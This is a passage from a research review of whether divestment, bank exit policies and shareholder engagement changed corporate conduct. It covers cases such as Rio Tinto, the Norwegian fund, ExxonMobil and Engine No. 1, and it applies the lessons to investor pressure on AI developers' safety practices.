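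The mining company Rio Tinto satisfied a fund's screen without reducing any harm. The fund excluded it in 2008 because it had a stake in Indonesia's Grasberg mine, which was dumping huge amounts of waste rock into a river. Rio Tinto sold the stake to an Indonesian state company in 2018, and the fund readmitted it the next year, though the mine kept operating. An AI developer could meet a similar condition by selling its companion chatbot to a private company that no ethical investor could influence.

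Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund in November 2025. A few months earlier, the fund had excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar because Israel used its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian homes. The US government objected to the exclusion. Ministers feared the same rules would force the fund to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which supply cloud computing to Israel and were among its largest holdings. The government appointed a committee to rewrite the rules by October 2026 and left existing exclusions in place.

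This is directly relevant to AI because all three companies develop advanced models or finance developers that do. The fund had excluded well over a hundred companies without great difficulty, but most were a tiny part of its portfolio. When its rules might have led it to exclude companies big enough to affect its returns and its country's relations with the United States, parliament changed the rules. Other large funds would probably come under similar pressure if they tried to exclude the leading developers.

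### Whether the laws would have come anyway

If share sales have so little direct effect, the best case for divestment is that it changes opinion and law. A student campaigner told the Daily Bruin that he saw divestment as a political tool rather than an economic one. *Voice Through Divestment*, an academic paper, argues that pledges help change social preferences and that the net-zero promises of countries and companies reflect the movement's success.

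Ansar and colleagues noticed a pattern of laws following divestment campaigns, but this is weak evidence that the campaigns led to the laws. Public anger over apartheid could have produced both the campus protests and the sanctions. Campaigns that were followed by a law are also more likely to become famous and be studied.

The order of events helps distinguish the three cases. American tobacco law can't owe much to divestment, since the warning labels and advertising ban came about twenty years before universities sold their shares, and CalPERS sold two years after the major settlement. The timing fits better in South Africa's case, because universities, cities and states had been arguing about divestment for years when Congress passed the 1986 sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Those arguments put South African politics before hundreds of local boards and councils. They probably made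 sanctions easier to pass, though protests outside the South African embassy and television pictures from the townships also helped. With fossil fuels, Becht and colleagues found that attention to divestment pledges peaked before the wave of net-zero commitments, but the Paris climate agreement, alarming scientific reports and the school strikes also preceded many of those commitments.

Better evidence would come from comparing pledges whose publicity or success differed by chance. Some universities must have announced divestment on the day of an earthquake or an election result, when other news drew most of the attention. If opinion and share prices moved after pledges on quiet news days but not after similar pledges on busy ones, publicity was probably responsible. Researchers could also compare cities where councils narrowly approved divestment with cities where they narrowly rejected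 it, since the two groups should have had similar politics beforehand. If the cities that divested went on to pass stricter climate rules, or their representatives voted differently on national laws, it would be difficult to argue that the same would have happened without divestment.

In a 2025 presentation of the research on viral pledges, Becht says that fossil fuel divestment campaigns face strong opposition from the industry and from politicians. This may mean that companies fear the campaigns' political effect, or that their managers dislike public criticism. A group of universities planning to divest from AI developers could resolve more of this question than historical research can by choosing at random which of them announces first, then polling students, residents and legislators in each place.

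## Firm-level studies of conduct under ESG pressure

A boycott can lower a company's share price without changing what the company does. Economists have therefore also measured conduct directly, mostly with pollution records, at companies whose shareholders or banks care about the environment. Their results conflict, partly because they studied different kinds of pressure and companies.

### Choosing good companies or changing them

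Companies in ESG funds tend to behave better than others, either because the funds improve them or because the funds buy companies that already behaved well. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations by studying an event that brought money into responsible funds for a reason unrelated to companies' conduct. When Morningstar began publishing its sustainability ratings, investors moved money into highly rated funds. If responsible owners improve companies, the companies in those funds should have improved after the money arrived.

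Heath and colleagues found that socially responsible funds picked companies with less pollution, more diverse boards, more satisfied employees and safer workplaces, but that extra money from the funds made no significant difference to how those companies behaved. About 81% of the funds claim to press companies to improve, yet the researchers found little evidence that they used shareholder proposals to do so. They call this "impact washing", because the funds own well-behaved companies but don't make them behave better.

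The study could have missed a small effect, since a responsible fund usually owns a tiny part of each company and spreads new money across many companies. Companies that already behave well also have less to improve.

### Pension funds and polluting plants

Large public pension funds own shares in dirty companies as well as clean ones. In 2020 CalPERS held shares in about 3,500 companies, of which 332 reported greenhouse gas emissions to the US government. In *Influence without Activism*, Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) tested whether such owners affect emissions by following 5,241 American industrial plants, belonging to 685 listed companies, from 2010 to 2021.

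The researchers treated a pension fund as greener the more Democrats sat on its board, because Democrats on average care more about climate change. A company's green ownership could then change for two reasons largely unrelated to its plants. A state election could bring in politicians who appointed different trustees, or a fund's bonds, property and private investments could rise in value, so the fund had to buy more listed shares to keep its planned mix of assets.

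When green funds owned one percentage point more of a company, its plants' emissions fell by about 3.6% more over the next four years, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1% to 6%. Ownership by Republican-run funds had no such effect. One point is a big change, since green funds owned only 0.9% of the average company, but the effect is still large for such a small shareholding.

Kahn and colleagues found no sign that the influence came from public confrontation. Companies with more green owners didn't receive more environmental proposals, and green funds didn't consistently vote against managers. Almost all the effect came from the three largest funds, two in California and one in New York, which are the best known to managers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that managers learn in private meetings what these owners want and try to accommodate them. An earlier version, *Divestment and Engagement*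 (2023), put more weight on active engagement.

If these estimates are right, divestment can backfire. If a green fund sold 1% of an oil company to buyers who don't care about the climate, the company's plants would emit about 3% to 4% more.

This result calls for caution because political party is a rough measure of a fund's preferences. Funds with mostly Democratic trustees were 13 percentage points less likely than other public funds to vote for environmental proposals, although funds in states with Democratic governors were 9 points more likely. The method also predicts a fund's holdings partly from its holdings the year before, so some bias would remain if green funds had already favored companies that were about to cut emissions.

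The emission cuts may also have done less good than they appear to. Power plants that cut emissions mostly did so by generating less electricity, and other plants probably made up some of the difference. Companies with more green owners didn't file more clean-technology patents or release less lead, nickel, ammonia, chromium or toluene, which investors rarely mention. Managers seem to have responded specifically to their owners' talk of carbon rather than to a general wish for a cleaner company.

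### After a scandal

In *Does Money Talk?*, Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022) compared companies after bad news about their environmental or social conduct, based on how much of their stock belonged to institutions that care about such conduct. These institutions sold relatively few shares after an incident. Yet where they owned one standard deviation more of a company's stock, greenhouse gas emissions fell by 36.5% more. This happened only if the managers' pay included shares.

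The proposed explanation is that managers feared further sales, which would have reduced the value of their own shares. In a 2021 draft, Gantchev and colleagues found that share prices temporarily fell more at companies with many such owners. Engagement didn't explain the improvements, which came mainly at companies with the most informative share prices. Managers may have inferred from the price that their shareholders were unhappy.

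The full 36.5% effect is hard to believe because so few shareholders sold. Institutions choose which companies to own, and those companies may also face stricter regulators or a more critical press, which could explain some of the effect. Customer pressure is a less likely explanation, because companies with more sales in countries where people care about these issues didn't improve more.

These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Heath and colleagues, because the studies covered different kinds of companies. ESG funds mostly own companies with few obvious problems, whereas Kahn and colleagues studied large polluters and Gantchev and colleagues studied companies in trouble. Managers can also find out what CalPERS wants more easily than what hundreds of small ESG funds want. Of the two positive results, the pension study by Kahn and colleagues deserves more weight, because ownership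 changes caused by elections and rebalancing are closer to random than institutions' own choices of which companies to hold.

Research summarized by Mirova, an asset manager, offers some further evidence on what happens when responsible owners leave. When companies dropped out of the MSCI ESG Leaders index, ESG index funds cut their stakes in them by 19.6%, and the companies' toxic releases rose by 28.7% compared with similar companies, mainly because they expanded. More expensive capital should have made them expand less, so the loss of watchful shareholders is a better explanation. Alternatively, the index may have dropped them because their conduct was already getting worse.

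### When dearer money makes a company dirtier

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that a boycott could do harm even if it succeeds in raising a polluter's cost of capital. They start from the large differences in companies' emissions. Travelers, an insurer, emitted 33,477 tons of carbon in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which makes cement and other building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. If Travelers eliminated its emissions, it would save as much carbon as Martin Marietta would by cutting 0.7%. Across all the companies they studied, the dirtiest fifth ("brown" firms) emitted on average 261 times as much relative to their output as the cleanest fifth ("green" firms).

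Cheaper capital can't make a green firm much greener, but more expensive capital can make a brown firm pollute more, because cleaner production usually requires spending now for a return later. Suppose a cement maker has $100 million to spend. It can patch up an old kiln and receive $110 million in a year, or build a cleaner kiln and receive $152 million in five years. If its cost of capital is 8%, these payments are worth $101.9 million and $103.4 million today, so it builds the cleaner kiln. At 9%, they are worth $100.9 million and $98.8 million, so it patches up the old one.

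Ethical investors have visibly changed the financing costs of few companies, so Hartzmark and Shue studied changes in financing costs from any cause. They estimated each company's cost of capital from its share price and expected profits. They also studied heavily indebted companies when business in their industry improved, which should make borrowing easier for them in particular, and high-dividend companies when investors were unusually keen on dividends. In all three tests, brown firms became dirtier when capital became more expensive and cleaner when it became cheaper, while green firms barely changed.

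The Evidence-Based Investor reports that a one-percentage-point rise in a brown firm's cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tons of emissions per $1 million of sales, or four to five tons with other measures of financing costs. For Martin Marietta, which emits roughly 1,000 tons per $1 million of sales, 6.2 tons would be an increase of about 0.6%. The 24-basis-point rise in Cheng and colleagues' severe scenario would add only about 1.5 tons.

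The result also concerns emissions per dollar of sales, which can rise while total emissions fall. If more expensive capital raises the cement maker's emissions per dollar of sales by 0.6% but cuts its sales by 5%, its total emissions fall by about 4.4%. Hartzmark and Shue accept that an investor who only wants brown firms to shrink may get that result, and that the net effect of divestment depends on forces they didn't measure.

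One of those forces is the reward for reform, since a conditional screen would reverse when a company cleans up, while an ordinary rise in interest rates wouldn't. Hartzmark and Shue reply that sustainable investors haven't offered brown firms much of a reward, because they judge firms by percentage cuts in emissions. If Travelers halved its emissions and Martin Marietta cut its own by 5%, Travelers would look ten times better, although Martin Marietta would have saved 15 times as much carbon. Investors also rewarded green firms more than brown ones for the same percentage cut.

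### Banks that stop lending

Banks have put more direct pressure on polluters than shareholders have. Whitehaven Coal's finance chief, Kevin Ball, said in 2020 that the company's banks supported it well. By 2023, he said coal producers were finding it increasingly difficult to raise outside money.

Companies find it harder to replace a bank than a shareholder. Suppose a coal company has borrowed from the same four banks for twenty years, and they know its mines, accounts and managers. If two of them leave, a new bank has to learn all this before it lends, and it may suspect that the others left because they saw a problem. Meanwhile, the old loans still fall due. Someone buying the company's shares, by contrast, needs to know only the price and a few published figures.

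Two studies used these long relationships to measure the effect of banks' climate policies. Kacperczyk and Peydró (2026), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, studied 27 banks that made broad climate commitments through the Science Based Targets initiative, which helps companies set emission targets. They compared companies that had borrowed from these banks between 2000 and 2012, well before the commitments, with companies that had not. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks that promised specifically to limit or end coal financing. They scored the strength of each bank's policy and used each coal company's past lenders to measure its exposure, so a company that had taken most of its loans from a bank with a strict policy counted as highly exposed.

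| | Kacperczyk and Peydró | Green and Vallee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowers | 2,216 companies in many industries | Coal miners and coal power companies |
| Comparison | Companies with emissions one standard deviation higher | Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher |
| Borrowing | Total debt 5.5% lower, bank debt 10.4% lower | New debt each year 20% lower |
| Company size | Smaller, with less investment | Smaller |
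| Emissions | No reduction | Plants 41% more likely to close in a given year, and lower emissions at those still running |

In both studies, the companies did not fully replace the money they lost. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that committed banks usually refused to join a loan rather than lending a little less, and that interest costs rose only slightly. The effect on borrowing was fairly small, though, given that one standard deviation in their data is a more than tenfold difference in emissions.

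The broad commitments probably failed to reduce emissions partly because they gave companies no reason to reform. The banks cut lending to high emitters whether or not those companies had made climate pledges, and showed no clear preference for the cleaner companies within an industry. The companies responded by cutting investment, and their profitability rose, which suggests that they gave up slower or less lucrative projects. Installing cleaner equipment is often that kind of project, as in the kiln example.

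The companies did improve their environmental ratings from the index company MSCI, mainly by disclosing and communicating more. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the banks' pressure worked.

Coal companies had fewer ways to avoid the banks' pressure. The banks that adopted coal policies had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt, and Green and Vallee found no sign that companies made up the loss by finding new lenders or selling shares. Coal companies also had a simple way to comply, which was to close a plant, whereas a chemical company told to "align with the Paris Agreement" had no single obvious step to take.

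The working paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that banks' coal policies had prevented a gigaton of emissions, without subtracting emissions from whatever replaced the lost electricity. The published version puts the reduction in emissions from energy production at 0.62 gigatons. The finding complicates Hartzmark and Shue's argument, because a shortage of money made some of the dirtiest companies emit less.

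Neither study establishes what caused the changes. Kacperczyk and Peydró's result was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies only within narrow industries, and they can't rule out that committed banks were quicker to see the financial risk in polluters. In Green and Vallee's data, borrowing fell mainly at mining companies, but the facilities that closed were power plants. The plants' owners may have closed them because they expected money to become scarce later, but that would be a less direct link between lost loans and closures. Five banks also account for 88% of the weight in Green and Vallee's estimate, so it depends heavily on those banks' customers.

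Other cases suggest that bank pressure works only when most lenders take part and keep their commitments. Green and Vallee describe research on banks that had promised to stop financing mountaintop coal mining but apparently kept lending. They also describe Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop certain customers. It affected so few banks that the customers moved to other banks and lost nothing.

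Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala (2024) found in *Banking on Carbon* that when cap-and-trade rules threatened to make companies pay for their emissions, banks charged private polluters higher interest and gave them shorter loans, but hardly changed their terms for listed companies.

### Selling the dirty plant

A company under pressure can also sell the part of its business that investors dislike. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) examined 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. Bad environmental publicity nearly doubled the chance that a company would sell such a plant. After the sale, toxic releases at the plant changed no differently from those at unsold plants.

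Sellers still benefited, as their environmental ratings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation and the US Environmental Protection Agency took action against them less often. Duchin and colleagues found that buyers were more often private or without an ESG rating, and so faced less scrutiny. Many were the seller's suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. After the sales, sellers talked more about their environmental policies when presenting results to investors.

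Companies choose which plants to sell, so they might have kept the ones they could clean up and sold the rest. Duchin and colleagues checked for this by adding up pollution at all the buyers' and sellers' plants, and found no overall reduction. Kahn and colleagues, however, found that companies with more green pension owners were no more likely to sell polluting plants. Companies may feel a more urgent need to look clean after a scandal than after a private conversation with a pension fund.

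### Lessons for AI developers

Researchers could use emissions data to check whether companies had really changed. Large American plants must report their carbon emissions every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency verifies the figures. Nobody measures the danger of an AI model in comparable units. Investors who press a developer on safety will mostly see its published policies and test reports. The polluters that lost bank loans improved this kind of evidence without polluting less.

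The pension study suggests that investors should also be specific. If managers cut carbon but not lead because investors mentioned only carbon, a developer whose investors ask about children's chatbots might fix only those chatbots. Investors who also care about severe risks would have to ask for particular measures, such as outside testing before release.

Bank pressure of the kind that hurt coal companies would be hard to repeat against the leading AI developers. Anthropic has ample cash after its November share sales, and Alphabet and Meta have large profits. Meta can also borrow by selling bonds to thousands of investors, who don't need a long relationship with it. OpenAI depends more on outside money, and the companies that build data centers with borrowed money most resemble coal companies. If most of their lenders refused to finance data centers for developers without adequate safety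 testing, computing power could become scarcer for those developers. A few banks acting alone would probably lose the business to other lenders.

A developer short of money might cut safety work first, though this is an inference from Hartzmark and Shue's work and no one has measured it. Two months of testing costs money and delays revenue, while the accident it might prevent could be years away or never happen. A developer with a year's cash left therefore has good reason to release the model now. It might also make its chatbot harder to leave, because that brings in subscription money quickly.

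A shortage of money could also reduce risk, because training larger models is expensive. A developer that trained half as many advanced models and tested each a little less might still be safer overall, just as a shrinking cement maker can emit less in total while becoming dirtier per dollar. This applies less to companion chatbots, which a company can keep running on models it already has. Cutting a developer's funding therefore seems more likely to worsen manipulative products than severe risks.

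Cutting output would also achieve less in AI than it did in coal. When a coal plant closes, a cleaner source often replaces it, since almost any alternative emits less. But if an AI developer trains fewer models, its customers can switch within days to a rival whose models may be no safer.

A developer could sell its companion chatbot to a private company, as Rio Tinto sold its stake in the Grasberg mine, and still supply the model behind it for a fee. Polluters that sold their plants similarly kept trading with the new owners. Investors who screened only the developer's own products would count the sale as reform. To prevent that, they would have to hold the developer responsible for what its business customers do with its models, and require it to stop supplying customers that break the rules.

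## Studies of shareholder engagement and activism

Investors who keep their shares can negotiate with a company's managers and threaten to vote against them if the talks fail. Researchers have linked such campaigns to changes in conduct, including lower pollution, but campaigners often choose companies that were likely to change anyway.

### From a letter to a fight over the board

Engagement usually begins in private. A pension fund might write to a chemical company about leaks at its plants and, if the reply is vague, ask to meet its managers or directors. If the meeting achieves nothing, the fund can file a shareholder proposal, which at an American company requires holding only $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one. The company may then offer a concession, such as a yearly report on leaks, if the fund withdraws the proposal. Without a deal, the proposal goes to a vote at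 the annual meeting unless the company has legal grounds to exclude it.

Most of these votes are advisory, so a company can ignore even a majority. Votes on directors are harder to ignore, and unhappy shareholders can vote against the sitting directors or nominate rivals. Nominating rivals starts a proxy fight, in which both sides ask the other shareholders for their votes.

Vote counts omit the requests that companies grant before a vote. If funds file ten proposals, withdraw four because the companies grant their requests, and lose the votes on the other six, no proposal passes but 40% of the requests succeed. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of the proposals American companies received for their 2026 meetings went to a vote. Counting every withdrawal as a success would also be wrong, because a fund may have given up, or accepted a report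 when it wanted the company to fix the problem.

### Private talks at 613 companies

Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active Ownership*, studied one large asset manager that raised ESG concerns with 613 listed American companies between 1999 and 2009. They followed 2,152 series of contacts, each with one company about one issue, and counted a series as successful if the company made the change the manager had asked for.

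By that definition, 18% succeeded. The rate was 24% for corporate governance and 13% for environmental and social issues, which also took more contacts. Successful engagements took about a year and a half on average. Companies agreed more often when they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change, and when the manager worked with other investors.

In the year after the first contact, the shares of companies that agreed beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1%. Karakaş and colleagues found no market reaction when the talks failed. The changes may have made companies more profitable, since returns on assets improved after successful talks on environmental and social issues. But a company whose business is already improving can more easily agree, and its shares would have done well without the manager's help.

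The success rate also depends on what the manager asked for, because a new written policy and a rebuilt plant each count as one success. A manager can therefore raise its rate by making easy requests.

### Index managers and carbon emissions

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street mostly run index funds, so they can't threaten to sell their shares in a company while it stays in the index, but they are among the largest shareholders of most big companies. Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, collected the managers' own lists of companies they had met or called. BlackRock listed 1,458 companies over a year and State Street 686, while Vanguard listed 356 over six months. These were 3% to 9% of the companies in each manager's portfolio. The managers were more likely to meet or call large companies and heavy emitters.

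At large companies, a rise of about two percentage points in the three managers' combined stake was associated with a 2% fall in emissions, but smaller companies showed no such link. Per percentage point of ownership, the fall was less than a third of the effect that Kahn and colleagues found for green pension funds. The link appeared only where the three managers together held more than 3% to 4% of a company, and mainly in the last years of the 2005–2018 data, after they had begun to speak publicly about climate change.

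The managers' influence could explain this pattern, but governments and customers were also putting more pressure on large polluters in those years. Ormazabal and colleagues therefore looked at companies near the boundary between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 stock indexes, where small differences in market value decide which index a company joins. The three managers came to own more of the companies that landed in the Russell 2000, and those companies' emissions then fell. This is better evidence that the managers' ownership caused emissions to fall, although companies near the boundary are usually much smaller than those behind the main result.

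### New York City's campaign

In November 2014, New York City's pension funds began filing proposals for proxy access at many companies at once. Proxy access lets long-term shareholders put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. The funds chose some companies for their climate risk and others for high executive pay or a lack of board diversity. In *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026) compared plants owned by the companies chosen for climate risk with plants owned by similar companies that the campaign did not target.

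Toxic releases relative to sales fell by about 15% more at the targeted companies' plants, while production stayed the same. The plants modified equipment and improved operating practices, and power plants spent more on pollution controls. Public air monitors within two miles also recorded less pollution, providing an independent check on the companies' self-reported releases. However, their fine-particle readings fell by nearly 30%, which a 15% cut at one plant can hardly explain, since traffic and other sources also produce particles.

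Naaraayanan and colleagues also tested whether the pollution had moved elsewhere. They found similar reductions at electric utilities, which can't easily produce abroad, and at companies that did little offshoring. The result also held when they kept only plants that had reported releases every year, so closures don't explain it. These tests could still miss cases where a plant started buying a dirty component that it used to make.

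Nearly 90% of the proposals led companies to adopt proxy access, many without a vote. Companies that the campaign targeted over their pay or diversity didn't cut pollution, so managers seem to have responded to the specific complaint against them. They had reason to take it seriously because California's two largest pension funds, which supported the campaign, and New York City's funds together managed over $650 billion and could have used proxy access to replace directors.

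The reforms appear to have been expensive. Profitability fell by 3.3 percentage points relative to similar companies, and share prices declined over the 20 days after the funds wrote to other shareholders asking for support. An early abstract by Naaraayanan and colleagues had reported no financial cost. The funds had picked companies with large reserves of coal, oil and gas, so some of the losses may have come from the collapse in oil prices under way when the campaign began. If the campaign did cause the losses, then shareholders can get companies to accept a real sacrifice, which many safety measures would require of an AI developer.

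### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

In December 2020 a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 announced that it would nominate four directors to the 12-member board of ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company. The fund had about $250 million and owned 0.02% of Exxon's shares.

*The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021) recounts that Engine No. 1's argument was mainly financial. Exxon's market value had halved since 2010, and its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion. Engine No. 1 said that Exxon was investing in oil and gas that would be profitable only at prices above $87 a barrel, while its competitors needed $47 to $60. Over five years, Exxon planned to spend $3 billion of a $125 billion budget on low-carbon technology. None of its independent directors had worked in the oil and gas industry, and three of the fund's four board candidates had experience in energy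 companies or energy policy that the board lacked.

CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, owned more than $300 million of Exxon shares and endorsed the candidates immediately. Engine No. 1 then held more than 100 meetings with other institutions. Exxon tried to head off the challenge by appointing three new directors of its own, which won over D.E. Shaw, another hedge fund.

At Exxon's annual meeting in May 2021, three of the four candidates won seats. BlackRock voted for all three winners, and Vanguard and State Street each voted for two. The fourth candidate had the support of large pension funds but of none of these three index managers, and received 295 million votes, while each winner received more than 1.2 billion. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports that the last winner finished 73 million votes ahead of the best-placed loser. BlackRock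 held about 283 million shares, so the last winner would almost certainly have lost without its votes.

The index managers gave business reasons for their votes. BlackRock said it was concerned about Exxon's strategy and long-term financial performance, and Vanguard said the candidates would improve the board's mix of skills. Other votes at the meeting also depended on how the proposers framed the issue. A request for an audit of "greenwashing" won 5.4% of the vote, while a request for a report on climate lobbying won 64.2%.

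Exxon's oil business has grown since then. Oil prices soared in 2022, and in May 2024 Exxon completed a $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large producer in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. The three new directors went along with the deal, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024). At the time of the vote, Exxon produced the equivalent of 500,000 barrels a day in the Permian. By 2024 it produced 1.3 million and was aiming for 2 million in 2027, although part of the increase was oil Pioneer would have pumped anyway. Exxon plans to raise its total output by about 10% in 2027, to the equivalent of 5 million barrels a day, according to EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Targets 5 Million Barrels of Oil Equivalent a Day in 2027* (2026).

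Exxon also raised its planned low-carbon spending to $30 billion, ten times the figure that Engine No. 1 had criticized, but cut it to $20 billion in December 2025. Its chief executive blamed weak demand and less supportive government policies, according to Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025). S&P Global's *ExxonMobil to moderate low-carbon investments, conditional on policy support* (2025) reports that Exxon said it would meet its 2030 targets for emissions intensity in 2026. These targets measure emissions relative to output, so total emissions can still rise. The new directors may have contributed to the larger budget, but Congress had also increased tax credits for carbon capture and hydrogen in 2022.

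Engine No. 1 won support by arguing that Exxon was wasting shareholders' money. Once high prices made drilling lucrative, shareholders with the same concern for returns had reason to favor more drilling.

Exxon has also made another shareholder revolt harder. In January 2024 it sued two investor groups over a proposal for faster emission cuts, and it continued the case after they withdrew the proposal. In 2025 it began letting individual shareholders, who owned about 47% of its shares at the time of the 2021 vote, give a standing instruction to vote with the board. It then arranged to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas on July 1, 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ExxonMobil To Complete Redomiciliation To Texas On July 1* (2026). Texas law allows listed companies to accept proposals only from shareholders who hold at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes.

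### Companies that were ready to move

Exxon had already accepted some of the activists' demands before the vote. Morningstar's *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats* pointed out at the time that the company had introduced emissions targets and tightened its spending. This makes it hard to tell how much any campaign achieved. Suppose 20 of 100 companies already plan to reform. A fund chooses to talk to 30 of the 100 because their managers sound receptive, and 15 of those 30 were already planning to reform. The fund will report a 50% success rate even if it influenced nobody.

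This objection applies to the private talks that Karakaş and colleagues studied, because the manager chose which companies to contact and how long to persist. It applies less to New York's campaign, because the funds picked their climate targets largely from a published list of the companies with the biggest fossil fuel reserves. Naaraayanan and colleagues still caution that their results hold only for the kind of company the funds chose.

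In many successes, the company also changed what it published but not necessarily what it did. In 2017 Exxon's shareholders passed a proposal for a report on climate risk, with support from BlackRock and Vanguard. BlackRock also voted against two directors because Exxon wouldn't let its board talk to shareholders. Ormazabal and colleagues report that Exxon then allowed such meetings, but Van Wert writes that shareholders still couldn't meet the independent directors before 2021. Exxon published a climate report in 2018 and announced plans to raise oil and gas production the same year.

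A report can still be useful because it gives the next campaign better information. But an AI developer could satisfy a request for a written testing policy within a month without running any extra tests.

### Falling support since 2021

Average support for ESG proposals at American companies rose from about 10% in 2004 to 29% in 2019 and peaked around the time of the Exxon vote. BlackRock and Vanguard each supported fewer than 5% of ESG proposals between 2015 and 2019, according to Van Wert. BlackRock backed 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021, but only about 4% in the year to June 2024. Vanguard backed none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States in 2024. Engine No. 1 therefore challenged Exxon in an unusually favorable year.

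No environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or in the 2026 votes that Zepralka and colleagues had counted by June. The number of environmental proposals fell from 182 in 2024 to 97 in 2026. Across all subjects, 36 of 425 proposals passed in 2026, nearly all of them on corporate governance.

| Subject of proposal | Median support in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Political contributions | 35% |
| Lobbying | about 15% |
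| Human rights | about 10% |
| Employee rights and safety | under 4% |
| Workforce diversity | under 2% |

Opponents of ESG filed about a fifth of the proposals that went to a vote, and these did especially badly. Many of the diversity proposals, for example, asked companies to examine the costs and legal risks of their diversity programs. The low figures in the last two rows therefore partly reflect the poor results of anti-ESG proposals, not only hostility to social causes.

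The index managers have said that many proposals became too prescriptive or asked for things companies were already doing. The managers also came under political attack. Republican officials withdrew state money from BlackRock, and in 2024 Texas and other states sued all three, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production.

Private engagement has also become riskier for index managers. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, changed its guidance for investors that own more than 5% of a company. Investors that press a company's management too hard may lose the right to use a short disclosure form meant for passive owners, and many index managers changed how they hold meetings as a result. This could matter more than the lost votes, because BlackRock and Vanguard rarely voted for ESG proposals in the years that Ormazabal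 and colleagues studied. If the two managers did reduce companies' emissions, they probably did so mainly through meetings and public statements. In June 2026 the SEC's staff were also working on a plan to amend the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals on the ballot, according to Zepralka and colleagues.

### What successful campaigns had in common

Engine No. 1 and New York City's funds gave other investors a self-interested reason to support them. Engine No. 1 promised better returns. New York's campaign may have cost shareholders money, but it formally asked for a voting right that many investors wanted for their own purposes. Someone asking for stricter testing of AI models could similarly argue that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

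Both campaigns also made requests that anyone could check, since it is clear whether a candidate has joined the board or a company's bylaws grant proxy access. A request to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check. Shareholders could tell whether a developer had complied if they asked it to have a named outside organization test every major model before release and to publish the results.

Exxon gives each share one vote, and no founder or family controls the vote, so a fund with 0.02% of the shares could win by persuading other shareholders. The same campaign, however strong its financial argument, would fail at a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

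Both campaigns needed support from large institutions. The three index managers held about 21% of Exxon's shares but cast close to 30% of the votes in 2021, because many other shareholders didn't vote. If managers with 30% of the votes oppose a proposal, it needs about 71% of the remaining votes to pass. The index managers might side with challengers again if an AI developer had performed as badly as Exxon had before 2021, but a developer that was earning its shareholders high returns would be much harder to challenge over safety.

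## AI shareholder proposals and who holds the votes

Few shareholders have voted for proposals about AI. At Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, the founders can outvote all other shareholders, so a campaign for safer models there would have to persuade the founders.

### The voting record

Shareholder proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 21.4% of the vote on average in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, counted at least ten such proposals at the three companies in 2026, more than in any earlier year.

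The drop after 2024 fits the wider fall in support for ESG proposals described above. The smaller drop in 2026 probably has another cause, because resubmitted proposals did about as well as they had in 2025. A request that Amazon report on how data centers will affect its climate targets won 20.1% in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026. A request for a report on the risks of the data used to train AI went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. Other requests did much worse and pulled the average down, including one for a council of workers to advise Amazon on AI, which won 0.001%.

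Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, written for ISS, another voting adviser, covers the whole American market. Support for AI proposals fell there too, but less than support for environmental and social proposals in general. The exception was AI proposals about the environment.

Many of the early proposals concerned misinformation. Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, led a series of them at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. Fortune (2024) reported that the Microsoft proposal won 21% of the vote in December 2023. In 2026 the Canadian fund manager Vancity asked Alphabet to pay for an outside assessment of what more the company could do to limit false information, and its proposal won 9.3%.

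Conservative groups also file AI proposals. One such group, the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), sponsored the training-data proposal, which won more support than any other AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026. Its text, in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight*, covers risks to the company's "operations and finances" as well as to public welfare. A proposal for Alphabet to report on AI bias against religious or political views won only 0.46% of the vote (PRI, *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*). Shareholders seem to care more about whether a request protects their investment than about the politics of its sponsor.

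### Almost nothing about severe risk

None of Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals in 2026 asked the company to test models for dangerous abilities, strengthen containment or delay a release. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) classes four of the ten as explicitly about AI, covering water use, board oversight, misinformation and training data. Hong lists 13 subjects of AI proposals across the market, from targeted advertising to weapons development. The list doesn't include losing control of an advanced model or its use by terrorists.

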